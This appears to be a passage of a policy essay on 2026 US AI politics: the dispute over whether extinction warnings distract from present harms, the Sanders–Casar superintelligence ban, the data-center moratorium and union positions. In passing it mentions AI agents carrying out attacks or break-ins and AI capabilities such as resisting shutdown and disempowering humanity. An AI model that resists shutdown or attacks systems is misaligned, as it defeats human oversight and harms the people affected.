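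Some facts count against the idea that the warnings are a sales pitch. Lennard herself noted that AI stocks had fallen during the latest round of warnings. Phillips pointed out that many of the people asking for precautions are independent academics, regulators and whistleblowers. He also cited Britain's AI Security Institute, though a critic could reasonably object that the institute had dropped its work on bias.

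The break-ins give little reason to be less suspicious of the companies, because a company can face a real danger and still lobby for whichever law suits it. LaCasse reports that on 9 September OpenAI urged congressional offices to "act now" on safety legislation, and its chief lobbyist called for mandatory national requirements. Such a law could restrain OpenAI or spare it from stricter state laws, depending on who could sue, who would do the testing, and which state laws it would override.

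### Did the alarm crowd anything out?

The argument about limited attention still holds almost entirely when the incidents are real. A real break-in takes up as much of a committee's time as a hypothetical one, and probably more, because members can demand documents and question executives under oath. The incidents make that time easier to justify, but it still doesn't help a tenant rejected by faulty software.

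California offers a rough test of the argument. At the start of September, unions were urging Governor Newsom to sign new workplace protections, according to CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* (2026). Coxon's resignation then made extinction a national subject, but Newsom still signed most of what the unions wanted by the end of the month. He signed SB 1119, the chatbot law, in the same week as the resignation. The legislature had already passed these bills, so the episode shows only that the alarm didn't stop Newsom from signing them.

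Marcetic complained that Americans were so fixated on hypothetical superintelligence that they were forgetting the harm AI already does. Yet CNN published its story about the Chinese ship during the debate over extinction. We can't judge the balance of news coverage from one story, but it shows that reporters could still get a present danger into the headlines.

People have also complained that debate about present harms is a distraction. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) welcomed the debate over data centers but worried that it was obscuring AI companies' growing political and financial power. If attention is finite, a campaign about electricity bills can draw it away from harms to job applicants, just as a campaign about extinction can.

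Lovely has heard this objection from people who work on present harms. In Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, he recalled being told that existential risk "takes the air out of the room". He argues in his book *Obsolete* that present harms and existential risk have the same causes, which Jacobin's review of the book, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), quotes as "competitive pressure, concentrated power, and a staggering lack of accountability". A company racing its rivals may release a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide, and may later release a far more dangerous system for the same reason.

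On this view, lawmakers needn't choose between the two kinds of harm, because a law that tackled the causes would reduce both. This reasoning works well for chatbots, where the same companies are responsible for both, but less well for biased hiring software, which often comes from small vendors that aren't trying to build AGI.

Lovely also describes AGI as a machine that "produces labor itself", which makes it a subject for unions as much as for safety researchers. He thinks companies shouldn't even pursue such a machine without strong public support and a scientific consensus that it is safe. This description ties AGI to workers' interests more directly than most warnings do, but it also depends more on the forecast, because a union that expects no such machine for 50 years has little reason to put it ahead of workplace surveillance.

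### What Sanders and Casar put in their bills

Senator Bernie Sanders has tried harder than almost anyone in Congress to address both AI's present harms and the risks of AGI. That drew a version of the distraction argument in July 2026, when The Nation's *Bernie Sanders has AI policy all wrong* accused him of believing industry stories that exaggerate AI's powers and "distract from the real material effects" of the industry's products. It contrasted him with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had listened to victims of deepfakes. But it also called a moratorium on data centers essential, and Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had proposed one together.

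On 3 September Sanders and Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The announcement cited the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

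Despite the bill's title, the ban could also cover AGI. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The definition also includes AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Reporters who covered the finished bill on 23 September mentioned only AI that "exceeds" human abilities, so the sponsors may have narrowed the definition or the reporters may have simplified it. The ban is based on what a system can do, so it doesn't depend on a forecast of when anyone will build one.

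The summary lists no labor or civil-rights protections. The new department's general purpose, to protect the public from "the dangers of artificial intelligence", might be broad enough for it to regulate biased software, but its listed duties concern dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown or launching cyberattacks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), which describes the finished version, also mentions no protections for workers or against discrimination. Sanders told reporters on a press call that AI could also endanger democracy and the financial system, but his remark doesn't create any legal rights.

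The two sponsors dealt with jobs in other bills.

| Proposal | What it offers workers or civil rights | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nothing specific in the official summary | Unveiled 23 September 2026, then without a bill number |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | Union labor on construction; civil rights among the conditions for lifting the moratorium | Introduced 25 March 2026 and sent to the Senate Commerce Committee |
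| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Public ownership of half of the largest AI companies | Introduced 18 June 2026 |
| 32-hour workweek bill | A shorter standard workweek | Reintroduced September 2026 |
| Casar's tax on AI | Money for workers and communities | Introduced in the House |

No committee appears to have voted on any of them.

The data-center bill comes closest to combining both agendas in one text. It would stop construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers, according to its long title (U.S. Senate, 2026). That law would have to ensure that AI doesn't harm "health, privacy, civil rights, and the future of humanity", according to Reader Supported News' *Bernie Sanders and AOC Want to Pump the Brakes on AI Development*. Companies that wanted to resume building would have a reason to accept civil-rights rules, but until the law passed, someone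 rejected by hiring software would gain nothing from the bill.

The bill's labor terms are more definite. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) requires union labor, prevailing wages and registered apprenticeships on new data centers. These terms protect the people who build data centers, but people whom AI might replace would have to rely on a broader condition that AI's economic gains benefit workers. The sponsors also used warnings about advanced AI to promote the bill, citing the 2023 pause letter and remarks by Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis in favor of slowing down in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office.

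Rep. Greg Casar's tax takes the most sensible approach to uncertain forecasts. His office said in a statement that the tax will raise little money if predictions of mass job losses are wrong, but that workers will suffer if the predictions are right and Congress hasn't prepared. Legislators could support such a tax without agreeing on whether or when AGI will arrive.

Sanders's other bills suggest that he still cared about workers while he worried about superintelligence. He reintroduced the bill for a 32-hour week nine days before he unveiled the ban (Walker, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Reintroduces Bill to Make 32-Hour Workweek New Federal Standard*). He had already said in June, when he announced the wealth fund, that AI threatened jobs, privacy and mental health (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). But introducing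 a bill takes much less effort than passing one, so these bills are weak evidence of how Sanders would use his influence if one of them had a chance of passing.

### Where unions and civil-rights groups stand

On 15 September Sanders and Casar spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington on AI legislation. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, shared the stage with Sanders. Both denounced technology oligarchs and called for regulation, according to Democracy Now!'s *Bernie Sanders y Steve Bannon encabezan una “Asamblea Pro-Humanos”* (2026).

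Two union presidents, Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO and Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, also took part. The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), a hostile account from the far left, condemned them for joining hands with "the fascist right". Their presence shows that union leaders were willing to campaign alongside people worried about superintelligence, but it doesn't amount to an endorsement of the ban. Neither the AFL-CIO nor the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights appears to have taken a public position on it. (A coalition letter on frontier safety, sent to Senate leaders the day after the assembly, had almost no civil-rights signatories.)

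The ban's known supporters include employees of the companies it would restrict. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer, speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. It's hard to see a call for prison sentences in one's own industry as marketing. But the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban and asked for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported.

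The ban on superintelligence has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins. The sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next Congress. On 2 December, In These Times' *There's Never Been a Better Time to Pass the PRO Act* urged unions to press "the incoming Democratic Congress" for laws that make organising easier. Trump could still veto those laws and any ban.

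To prepare for a majority, House Democrats had also planned a select committee on AI with subpoena power. Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu led the effort, and the party's House leader was reportedly open to it, according to LaCasse. Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI may resist the plan, since they would have to share that oversight with the new committee.
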